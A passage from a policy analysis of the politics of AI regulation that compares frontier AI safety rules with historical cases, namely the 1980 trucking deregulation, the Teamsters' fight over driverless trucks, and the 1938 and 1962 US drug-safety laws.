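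These victories do little directly for frontier safety. A town that bans a data centre avoids the noise, but the company can train the same untested model elsewhere. The neighbours' grievance may also end when the project moves. Some neighbours have kept campaigning, however, and state politicians have noticed. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in early 2026, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one.

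Job losses have been slower to produce organised opposition, partly because many of them are hard to see. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. AI is a possible cause. The gap comes from people employers never hired rather than from layoffs. Workers who are laid off together know one another and know whom to blame, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application doesn't know whether AI took the job and has no colleagues to complain with.

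Future losses may be just as scattered. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. These figures include the effects of other automation and economic trends as well as AI. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transport. Most of these workers share an occupation but not an employer, which makes it harder for them to organise. The exceptions are groups such as unionised truck drivers, who can foresee the threat from driverless trucks and already have a union to fight it.

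Companies have begun to organise help for workers. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are partners in RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). The nonprofit may help workers find new jobs, but it does not give them their own organisation that could demand limits on automation.

### Which classifications are firm

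Copyright and data-centre siting are the clearest cases in which both sides include people or companies with enough at stake to organise, however the rules are described. The benefits of frontier safety rules are just as clearly diffuse, except that some companies would gain protection against hacking.

Who bears the cost of frontier safety rules depends on how legislators write them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its direct costs are therefore concentrated on those developers, despite opponents' claims about consumers, but the threshold does not determine how the costs divide among them. A law that applied the same duties to every business using AI would spread its costs widely, and small firms would be right to worry about it.

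Framing matters more for the remaining rules. Limits on automation look like a fight between workers and employers, but customers would also pay higher prices. Disclosure duties are majoritarian if they apply to everyone, but a labelling rule for three makers of image generators would be entrepreneurial. Age checks for chatbots seem to burden only the companies, but adults would also have to prove their age.

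More than with other AI rules, who gains and who loses from a ban on state AI laws depends on what the ban is compared with. Compared with the laws now in force, it gives companies a concentrated benefit and takes protections away from the people those laws cover. CCIA compares it with a future of 50 conflicting sets of state rules, and on that basis everyone gains. Unions and child-safety groups already defend the state laws, so in practice the fight is interest-group politics. Under floor preemption, stricter state laws would survive, so companies would gain much less.

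## How trucking firms and their union lost their protection in 1980

For 45 years, interstate trucking in the United States was a textbook case of client politics. A federal agency kept new companies out and let existing ones agree on prices, while everyone who shipped or bought goods paid a little more. In 1980, Congress removed most of this protection despite opposition from the main trucking association and the Teamsters union, which represented many drivers. Both were well organised and had a lot to lose, and they were defending the existing law, which is usually easier than changing it. Scholars still disagree about why they lost.

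### How the protection worked

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways since 1887, took charge of trucking under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. An Econlib article by the economist Thomas Gale Moore attributes the law to lobbying by state regulators, the Commission and especially the railways, which were losing freight to trucks. Truckers opposed the law at first, as Belzer (1994) recounts in *Paying the Toll*, but their industry's profits came to depend on it.

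The law required every trucking company to hold a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". Companies already operating in 1935 could get one automatically by documenting their past service. Yandle took this kind of grandfather clause as a sign of bootleggers at work. A newcomer had to apply, and existing truckers could object. If one of them said it would like to carry the goods, the Commission turned the newcomer down, even if nobody was yet offering the service.

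The law also made it hard to compete on price. Companies had to file their rates with the Commission 30 days in advance, and anyone could inspect them. If another trucker or a railway protested, the Commission normally suspended the new rate while it investigated. In 1948, Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted truckers from the antitrust laws so they could set rates together.

Certificates specified goods and routes in great detail. A company allowed to carry tiles from one city to another often had to drive back empty. A company with rights from Cleveland to Buffalo that bought another's rights from Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter.

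Economists could estimate the cost of regulation by comparing rates for regulated and exempt goods. Rates were 20 to 40 per cent lower when the same products were exempt. Truckers charged nearly 50 per cent more to carry cooked poultry, which the Commission regulated, than fresh poultry, which it did not. The price of a licence also indicated the cost of regulation, because buyers were paying for protection from competitors. Firms usually entered a market by buying an existing company's rights, and by the mid-1970s a route licence was worth about half a million dollars at 1982 prices, according to Langlois (2021), in *An Elephants’ Graveyard*.

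### Who got the money

The extra money from high rates can go to owners, but it can also be lost to wasteful routes or spent on higher wages. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) examined how trucking companies' share prices responded to announcements of deregulation. Investors' expectations of future profits fell by 8 to 19 per cent of the firms' total value. The news should have made little difference if regulation had only covered the companies' costs, so owners had been collecting at least some of the extra money.

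*Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) estimates that union drivers captured more than two-thirds of the trucking industry's rents under regulation, while non-union drivers received no significant share. Union drivers earned 50 per cent more than non-union drivers under regulation and less than 30 per cent more afterwards, a fall that Rose estimated cost them between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. A recession in 1981 also weakened the union, so deregulation may not explain the entire fall, but comparing union with non-union drivers removes any effect that was the same for both.

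Employers and unions usually fight over wages, but trucking companies and their union both wanted high freight rates, because a company could more easily afford a pay rise if no cheaper competitor could take its customers. This shared interest made them a powerful coalition in Washington.

### From journal articles to a law

A few economists criticised trucking regulation from the start. Beginning in 1935, James C. Nelson published a series of articles against it, and in 1959 four others wrote an influential book on competition in transport. In a 1962 message to Congress, President Kennedy recommended less regulation of freight, but the system lasted almost two more decades.

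The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, quoted by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2020), describe how the criticism grew within a decade from a "random critique" in obscure journals into an effort with substantial support inside the government. It also attracted non-economists such as Ralph Nader, the country's best-known consumer advocate, who co-wrote a 1973 law review article comparing the government to a monopolist.

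President Ford asked Congress for a deregulation bill in November 1975 and then appointed several commissioners who favoured competition. President Carter appointed more. In 1978 and early 1979, the Commission issued a flurry of new rules and policy statements to try to reverse its history of protecting the industry (Rose, 1988, *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*). The large carriers and the Teamsters fought the changes at the Commission's hearings, in court and in Congress.

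While the Commission kept newcomers out, the industry's allies in Congress only had to stop bills from passing. After these appointments, the Commission began letting newcomers in. Deregulation would now continue unless Congress passed a law to restrain the Commission, and Carter threatened to veto any bill that did not deregulate enough. Moore thinks this was probably the most important reason Congress acted.

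The bill also needed a champion, and Senator Edward Kennedy, who fits Wilson's description of a policy entrepreneur, took that role. He chaired a subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly and did not belong to the committee that oversaw the Commission, so he had less reason to protect the Commission's usual clients. He held public hearings on trucking in October 1977 and sent Congress a bill together with Carter in June 1979. Prices were rising fast, and the two men presented deregulation as a way to lower them. Carter complained that trucks were "rattling back and forth empty" and wasting diesel because of the Commission's rules, an example voters could understand even though few knew what a certificate of public convenience was.

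An unusually broad coalition backed the bill. It included consumer groups, large shippers such as Sears, DuPont and Lever Brothers, and the National Federation of Independent Business, which spoke for small shippers. It also included truckers. Many drivers who owned their trucks could not get certificates. Mike Parkhurst, who had sold his truck in 1961 to start the magazine *Overdrive*, told them they were slaves to a monopoly of big firms, union bosses and corrupt officials. *The Populist Appeal of Deregulation* (2009) describes how he helped organise a strike by tens of thousands of independent truckers in the summer of 1979. The strikers wanted the government to dismantle the federal trucking bureaucracy.

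The established industry was also divided. Some member companies of the American Trucking Associations carried goods under contract or hauled only their own, and they welcomed fewer restrictions. They refused to join in condemning all reform, which weakened the association's lobbying.

The Senate passed the Motor Carrier Act by 70 votes to 20 and the House by 367 to 13, and Carter signed it on 1 July 1980. The law made certificates much easier to get, required the Commission to remove most limits on goods and routes, and let companies raise or lower rates by 15 per cent without challenge. Despite these margins, the industry's defeat was only partial. The Teamsters and the trucking association had prevented a complete end to economic regulation, and the law put some limits on what the Commission could do. Companies still had to file their rates and could still agree on some increases together.

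### Winners and losers

The number of licensed carriers rose from about 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990, and the price of a licence fell to almost nothing. Many of the new carriers did not employ union drivers. The union share of the trucking workforce fell from around 60 per cent in the late 1970s to 28 per cent by 1985. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites an estimate that lower rates were saving shippers about $6.8 billion a year, in 1977 dollars.

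Belzer, who wrote his study for the Economic Policy Institute, thinks most of this gain came out of workers' pay. He reports that real wages for trucking employees below supervisor level fell by 26.8 per cent between 1978 and 1990, and calculates that 83 per cent of the economic gain was a transfer from them to manufacturers and shippers. Belzer and Rose agree that drivers lost heavily, but their figures are hard to reconcile, since even her highest estimate of union losses is less than a quarter of $6.8 billion. Belzer also counts non-union workers, so the comparison depends heavily on how much of the fall in their pay was caused by deregulation.

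The reform also covered only trucking between states. Florida had deregulated trucking within the state in 1980, but most states still controlled entry and prices in the early 1990s. Moore noted that it cost about 40 per cent more to ship jeans to Dallas from El Paso than from Taiwan. Truckers who lost their federal protection in 1980 therefore kept much of their state protection until 1994, when Congress overrode most of these state controls.

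### Ideas, strategy or shrinking rents

Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) emphasizes the role of ideas. In its account, economists convinced officials and politicians that this kind of regulation hurt the public, and those leaders acted on the argument even though powerful groups opposed it. This fits the argument's slow spread from academic journals to the Commission. It also explains why a Republican president, a Democratic one, a liberal senator and Ralph Nader all wanted deregulation, although they had little else in common.

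Ideas do not explain the timing so well, because economists had been making the argument for deregulation since 1935. They also do not explain why Congress accepted it for trucking but not for television broadcasting or merchant shipping. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, thought the economic case was just as strong in those industries.

In *Braking the Special Interests* (1987), Dorothy Robyn attributes the victory to political strategy. She describes how the reformers used economic evidence, held together a coalition of groups with different aims, and used the Commission's decisions to put pressure on Congress. This fits the order of events, since the Commission changed its rules before Congress acted. It also explains why the bill passed under Carter when Ford's had not, even though the economic argument was the same. But this account may give strategy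 too much credit, because any winning campaign looks clever in retrospect. Inflation created much of the pressure for reform, and the same strategy might have failed in a decade of stable prices.

Peltzman's 1989 explanation relied much less on persuasion. He had argued in 1976 that regulators weigh the votes of those who gain against the votes of those who lose, and in 1989 he applied this reasoning to deregulation. Regulation can raise an industry's costs, and new technology can help customers avoid it. Both reduce the gains from regulation, until the groups that benefit have too little at stake to keep defending the rules and their coalition breaks up.

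Peltzman's argument fits the railways better than trucking. Railway owners earned an average return of only 2.2 per cent on their equity between 1970 and 1975, several companies went bankrupt, and the industry asked Congress to loosen the rules. Trucking showed some signs of decline. The number of workers under the Teamsters' main national contract fell throughout the 1970s, as customers moved freight to cheaper carriers or bought their own trucks. But a route licence was still worth half a million dollars, and union drivers still earned 50 per cent more than others. If the rents had nearly gone, the announcements that Rose studied would not have reduced the value of trucking companies by up to 19 per cent. Langlois, who accepts Peltzman's mechanism for some industries, gives political entrepreneurs much more of the credit in trucking.

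Crandall makes a different argument based on rents. He compares industries and finds that Congress deregulated those whose owners had relatively little to lose. He estimates that trucking owners lost perhaps $400 million, and thinks that Congress could not take away the much larger rents in television. This may explain why the owners did not fight harder, but it does not explain why the drivers lost. Before the vote, the Commission had predicted that deregulation would reduce truckers' wages by 21 per cent within five years, and Congress passed the bill anyway. Crandall suggests that unions were in decline and that the Teamsters' standing within the labour movement did not help them. That may be true, but it attributes the drivers' defeat to their union's weakness rather than to the size of the rents.

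Robyn's account therefore fits trucking best, although the strategists she describes needed the economists' evidence. All three explanations also have to account for the large shippers, who were not a latent group. A manufacturer that spent $100 million a year on trucking and expected deregulation to cut the bill by 5 per cent would expect to save $5 million a year, easily enough to pay for a lobbyist. Households would benefit only if shippers passed on their savings. The reform was partly interest-group politics, with Sears and DuPont on one side and the Teamsters on the other, although it looks like entrepreneurial politics because its sponsors talked about consumers.

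Shippers do not fully explain the 1980 reform, because they had paid high rates for decades without getting a law. They could also avoid those rates by buying their own trucks. They probably made it easier to pass a reform that already had political support. A frontier AI safety rule has fewer natural allies of this kind, though they include industries that fear hackers.

### The Teamsters and driverless trucks

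Teamsters drivers could now lose their jobs, as well as their higher wages, to self-driving trucks. The union has campaigned hardest in California, where it wants the law to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not allow companies to test or operate self-driving vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. No other state had such a ban, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

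| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Legislature passes AB 316, requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving vehicles; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it |
| 2024 | Legislature passes AB 2286, with the same aim; Newsom vetoes it |
| 2025 | Assembly passes AB 33, on driverless deliveries, by 57 votes to 7; the bill stalls in the Senate |
| April 2026 | DMV lifts the ban on heavy self-driving vehicles |
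| August 2026 | Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, receives the first permit to test them; the Teamsters sue |

Unlike the two bills that Newsom had vetoed, AB 33 would have allowed driverless trucks to travel between depots but banned vehicles without a human operator from delivering goods to homes, or to businesses that would use or sell those goods. The ban would also have covered small delivery vehicles that were already legal. The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025).

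The alliance of 1980 has broken up. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025) lists unions, consumer groups and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in favour of the bill. Its opponents included self-driving vehicle companies such as Waymo, Aurora and Kodiak, along with grocers, manufacturers and chambers of commerce. The National Federation of Independent Business again opposed the Teamsters, 45 years after helping to defeat them in Congress.

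Trucking firms no longer share the union's interest either. Under the old rules, high rates paid for both profits and wages, but a driverless truck would save its owner the driver's pay. In ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026), the owner of a trucking company at the Port of Oakland welcomes the new rules and describes finding and keeping drivers as the industry's biggest problem. He is only one owner, but his reasoning would apply to many others.

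Before a manufacturer can apply to operate heavy vehicles commercially under the new rules, it must test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 500,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying, it must also prepare a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles are safe.

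In their lawsuit, the Teamsters call the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. The union estimates that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Teamsters California (2026) makes a narrower legal argument, that the DMV avoided a study of economic effects that state law required and ignored risks to other motorists. According to the Missoula Current, the union argues that self-driving companies will invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the state, and that rules with such a large effect need a full assessment. If the union wins on that ground, the DMV might only have to do the study and adopt the rules again, which would give the Teamsters time to seek a law from the next governor.

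The union has had more success as part of a larger alliance. In 2026, labour leaders asked Newsom to sign nine bills on AI and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the unions won on seven of the nine, including limits on the use of AI to fire workers, after several vetoes the year before. The Teamsters were among the unions that cosponsored the bills. Newsom may have agreed with the bills, but a governor who hopes to win a Democratic primary has good reason to listen to unions. On driverless trucks, a technology industry with a strong presence in his own state opposed what the unions wanted.

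### What trucking suggests about AI safety rules

The trucking case suggests that frontier developers could lose in Congress even if they are rich and well organised. They would be most likely to lose if a president or regulator had already begun to restrict them under existing law. Developers would then have a reason to negotiate over a bill, because blocking it would leave those restrictions in place. Supporters would also need to link the bill to something voters already worried about, as Carter and Kennedy did with inflation, and find business allies who expected to gain from it. A split among developers would help, as the split among truckers did.

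As with airline deregulation, the main weakness of this comparison is that the reform removed a rule, while AI safety requires the government to impose and enforce one. The Commission could open up trucking simply by approving applications it used to reject. An AI regulator would need the legal power to demand information, staff who could judge the quality of a developer's tests, and the will to punish companies that broke the rules. By comparing the rates for cooked and fresh poultry, trucking reformers could also show in advance what their policy would achieve, but supporters of frontier safety rules have no such evidence.

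Congress also imposed costly new rules in this period. Crandall lists major laws on clean air, workplace safety, drinking water and toxic substances, all passed between 1970 and 1980. The trucking case does not show how those laws passed or whether regulators enforced them. The Teamsters' experience in California suggests that imposing a requirement can be much harder than removing one. They twice persuaded the legislature to pass a bill requiring a human in every heavy self-driving truck, and the governor vetoed it both times.

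## How drug safety laws passed and what the industry won afterwards

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to give the government evidence that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, and since 1962, evidence that it works. These requirements are the closest precedent for a law that would make AI developers test their models before release. Well-organised drug makers fought both laws, but each passed within months of a disaster that frightened the public.

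### The 1938 law and a poisonous elixir

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against an adulterated or mislabelled medicine, but not against one solely because it was deadly. In 1933, Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to replace the law. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced the bill and later admitted he had not read all of it.

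*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939) is an insider's account of the next five years by a law professor who had helped write the first draft of the bill. The bill's opponents included makers of patent medicines, apple growers who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, and publishers who lived on advertising. One drug trade association had about 40,000 members, some 37,000 of them retail druggists. Nearly every member of the House had an affected business in their district, so the industry had the members and geographic spread that frontier AI developers lack. The bill also got little press attention. As far as Cavers could find, the New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

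The companies tried to narrow the bill rather than stop it. Cavers thought they feared that defeating it outright would lose them their customers' goodwill and lead to another campaign. In 1935, senators from North Carolina and Missouri, the home states of Vick Chemical and the maker of Listerine, won an amendment by 44 votes to 29. It would have limited the FDA to a single seizure of a mislabelled product in most cases, while the rest of the stock stayed on sale. In 1936, the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA control even advertising that affected health. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, had lobbied hard to keep that power for itself.

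In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that had saved many people with streptococcal infections. Its pharmacist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had checked only the mixture's appearance, flavour and fragrance. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), 105 patients died. The company had shipped 240 gallons, and the FDA tracked down almost all of what remained. Officials could legally seize it only because the label called the product an "elixir", a term reserved for solutions in alcohol, rather than a "solution".

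None of the earlier bills would have required a company to test a drug before selling it. After the deaths, Copeland and Virgil Chapman, a congressman from Kentucky, each introduced a bill requiring such tests, and the House committee added Chapman's version to the larger bill. A company now had to send the government the drug's safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods, and could start selling it after 60 days unless officials objected.

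The disaster's role in passing the rest of the bill is less clear. The FDA's own history describes a public outcry that pushed the law through Congress. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, claims more modestly that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened a stalled bill. Cavers, who admitted to being a biased judge, believed that some law had been likely all along and saw little sign of an outcry. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill, which is good evidence that the deaths did not create a mass movement.

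Most of the public support came from women's organisations, which already had members and leaders. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) credits a book by Ruth Lamb, an FDA employee, with winning many of them over. The book had the same theme as an FDA exhibit of harmful products nicknamed the "Chamber of Horrors". Consumers' Research, a more militant group, attacked the revised bill of 1934 as too weak. Cavers thought this attack discouraged liberal groups from helping to defend the bill when opponents later proposed far more damaging changes, while the women's organisations worked harder.

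The deaths did not build support for unrelated parts of the bill. Early in 1938, months after the poisonings, Congress left the regulation of advertising with the FTC, whose usual penalty for a false claim was an order not to repeat it. The apple growers won a new way to challenge regulations in court, although House and Senate negotiators weakened it. Publishers had already defeated a plan for government grades of food quality, which would have competed with advertised brands.

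### Kefauver, thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began investigating the drug industry in 1959 because he thought its prices were too high. In a Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1962), he pointed out that patients paid nearly 30 cents a tablet for one company's brand of prednisone, an arthritis drug, while another company sold the same drug for 3 cents. CIBA, a Swiss company, had offered the US military a blood-pressure drug at 52 cents per thousand tablets but charged druggists $39.50, about 76 times as much.

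Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked. To lower prices, it would also have made a company let any qualified rival produce its drug three years after receiving the patent, in return for a royalty of up to 8 per cent. Higby (2017) reports that the manufacturers' association feared price controls and the prescribing of generic drugs, which are unbranded copies. The Senate's patents subcommittee put the licensing plan aside for further study. In June 1962, administration officials, aides to other senators and industry lawyers met without Kefauver and removed much of the rest of the bill.

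A month later, Americans learned about thalidomide. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere had prescribed it as a mild sedative, and thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with missing or shortened limbs. It was not on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly judged the manufacturer's application incomplete, which kept the 60-day clock from running out. Kefauver's staff helped get her story to the Washington Post. The manufacturer had also given the drug to about 1,200 American doctors to try on patients. A 1962 FDA survey, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that 3,879 women of childbearing age had received it and that nine had given birth to a malformed child. Later counts found 17 such births.

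The Senate passed a strengthened bill unanimously in August. The House approved the final version 347 to 0 in October, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the victory to the national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. That fairly explains the timing, but the bill came from the investigation.

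The main reform had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. The new law made companies show "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because officials had missed a deadline. Thalidomide worked as a sleeping pill, and the old law had been enough to keep it off the market. The effectiveness rule passed because it was already in the bill and few legislators wanted to defend useless medicines that summer.

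Kefauver then tried to restore his licensing plan in a milder form. It would have applied only to drugs priced at more than five times their production cost, including a share of the company's research costs. James Eastland of Mississippi, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, replied that if patent rights lasted only three years, "there will be no research." John McClellan, who chaired the patents subcommittee, praised Kefauver but warned that the amendment might prevent any drug bill from passing that year. Kenneth Keating of New York added that the House committee handling the bill had no authority over patents. The public's impatience for a law had therefore become an argument for dropping the part that would have cost the industry most. The newspaper report *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* called the result a victory for Kefauver but noted that he had lost on prices.

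On the same day, senators debated a proposal to make doctors tell patients when they were receiving an experimental drug. Eastland objected that the FDA opposed the idea and that it could force doctors to tell dying patients how ill they were. The final law required consent, with exceptions. Thousands of women had just taken an experimental sedative, many without knowing it was experimental, which made consent much harder to oppose than price control.

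| | 1938 law | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bill before the disaster | Copeland's, from 1933 | Kefauver's, from 1961 |
| Main opponents | Patent-medicine makers, apple growers, publishers, the FTC | Drug manufacturers and their Senate allies |
| Entrepreneurs | Tugwell, Copeland, Chapman and FDA staff | Kefauver and his staff |
| What the disaster added or rescued | Safety tests before sale | Proof of effectiveness; control of experiments |
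| What the sponsors lost | FDA control of advertising; food grades | Compulsory licensing of patents |

### Fewer new drugs and fewer rivals

The 1962 law made it much more expensive to bring a drug to market. According to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted how many new drugs companies introduced before and after the law. Some were new chemical entities, which are compounds that nobody has sold as a drug before, and the rest were mostly combinations or copies of existing drugs.

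| Average per year | New chemical entities | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many new compounds would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the law. He then examined whether the missing drugs would have been useless. He reasoned that if doctors had often prescribed ineffective drugs before 1962, they would have learned from experience and stopped, and sales would have dropped. He found little sign of this. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without reducing the proportion of ineffective ones. He also concluded that it had cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices and a further $300 million to $400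 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

The economist Milton Friedman publicised these figures in Newsweek, and other economists challenged them. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the journal that had carried Peltzman's article. One difficulty is that sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and their doctors credit the pill. According to an FDA leaflet, experts who examined the medicines introduced between 1938 and 1962 faulted about 40 per cent of those on the market. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. Research productivity also fell, though by less, in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. The table gives both sides some support. The number of combinations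 and copies was already falling before 1962, but the number of new compounds was not, and it then dropped by more than half. The law probably caused a large part of that drop. The harm to health is much less certain, because it depends on how good the missing drugs would have been.

Large companies could bear the new costs more easily than small ones. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) found that regulation was a major reason innovation had become more expensive and riskier, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. The law also reduced competition for two decades, although Kefauver had wanted to increase it. A generic company that wanted to copy a drug approved after 1962 generally had to supply its own evidence that the drug was safe and effective, which protected brands whose patents had expired. By 1984,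 around 150 such drugs had no generic competitor. Congress then let generic companies rely on the original tests, and in exchange gave brand-name companies longer patents to make up for time lost in testing and review.

This is what the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts, but the large drug companies had fought the law. Their later advantage therefore does not prove that they designed it, and the same caution applies to an AI law that turns out to favour the largest developers. The law also let the FDA demand proof of effectiveness for drugs already on sale if they had been introduced since 1938, and the agency eventually found more than a thousand products ineffective. The drug company Upjohn went to court to keep one of them, the antibiotic Panalba, on the market and lost.

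### Why the industry did not capture the FDA

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA drew its strength from its reputation among doctors, scientists, legislators and the public, as well as from its legal powers. FDA officials worked to protect that reputation, and companies that needed approval for their next drug had good reason not to antagonize them. The officials also extended their powers before Congress did. The FDA's commissioner later testified that reviewers had considered effectiveness since 1938 for drugs against life-threatening diseases, because a dangerous drug could be worth taking only if it worked.

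*The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accepts much of this history but describes officials who exploited every opportunity to expand their influence. Neither version fits Stigler's view that an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Carpenter's earlier article, *Protection without Capture* (2004), argues that a regulator can favour established companies without being captured, because officials who have to guess at a drug's risks will tend to approve applications faster from companies they know well. An AI regulator that had worked with five developers for years might favour them for the same reason.

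A regulator that cares about its reputation has a reason to be too slow. If it approves a drug that kills 100 people, their families will testify before Congress. If it spends two extra years reviewing a drug that would have saved 1,000 people a year, 2,000 people die, but hardly any of their families will know the drug could have helped. Peltzman's critique was largely about these deaths from delay. Studies that tried to measure whether the FDA was too strict met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers, according to an essay from the Cato Institute.

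### AIDS patients and industry fees

AIDS made the victims of delays in drug approval visible. Many people with the disease in the 1980s knew they would die within a few years, which drugs companies were testing, and one another. They had far more at stake than ordinary drug consumers, and they organised quickly in cities such as New York and San Francisco. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters, many from the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs.

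Drug companies had wanted faster approvals for years, but they looked greedy when they complained about safety reviews. Dying patients could make the same complaint without looking greedy. In Yandle's terms, the patients were the Baptists and the companies were the bootleggers, except that this coalition wanted looser rules. The allies disagreed about drug prices. Burroughs Wellcome charged around $8,000 a year for AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, and cut the price by 20 per cent in 1989, days after ACT UP disrupted trading at the New York Stock Exchange.

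Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA when they apply for approval. The FDA used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. Companies had opposed earlier fee plans because they feared Congress would use the fees to replace the agency's existing budget. The 1992 law required the government to maintain its own spending on reviews. In the same year, the FDA formally allowed faster approval of drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test. The typical review time fell from about two years to roughly one by the end of the decade.

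Patients gained from this, and so did companies, which could sell a drug for longer before its patent expired. The law also gave the industry lasting influence, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay. By the 2020s, fees covered most of the agency's spending on human drugs. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. Companies still had to prove that a drug was safe and worked, but the fees changed how quickly officials had to judge the proof, a subject that few voters follow.

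### The long fight over prices

Kefauver's defeat on prices lasted for decades. In 2003 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, but barred the government from interfering in price negotiations between drug makers and the private insurers that run the benefit. Older people got help with their drug bills, and drug makers gained millions of insured customers without negotiating with the government as a single large buyer. Billy Tauzin, a congressman who had helped write the law, became head of the industry's main lobby group in 2005.

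Congress partly repealed the ban on Medicare negotiating drug prices in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, even though no drug disaster had occurred. Democrats controlled both chambers and used a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Large majorities of voters in both parties favoured negotiation, and the expected savings helped pay for the rest of the bill. AARP, a group for older Americans, also campaigned for the change. It attracts members partly with discounts and insurance, so its political power is a good example of what Olson called a by-product.

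Even then, Medicare can negotiate prices for only a limited number of drugs, all without generic competitors. The lower prices start no sooner than about nine years after approval for most pills and 13 years for biological drugs, which companies make from living cells. Prices for the first ten drugs took effect in January 2026, and the government estimated that they would have saved about 22 per cent had they applied in 2023. By then, the companies had already won a wider exemption for drugs that treat rare diseases in a budget law of July 2025, a change that will cost Medicare several billion dollars over ten years. The Trump administration also made deals with large drug makers, which agreed to cut some prices in return for relief from tariffs.

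### Would an AI disaster have the same effect?

The drug laws suggest that the industry will keep whatever a disaster did not touch. The rules on advertising in 1938 and on patents in 1962 both stayed largely as the industry wanted. The evidence is weaker that legislators respond to a disaster by passing safety rules someone has already drafted, because the most important clause of the 1938 law was written only after the poisonings. The reformers needed a bill far enough along for a new clause to be added in time.

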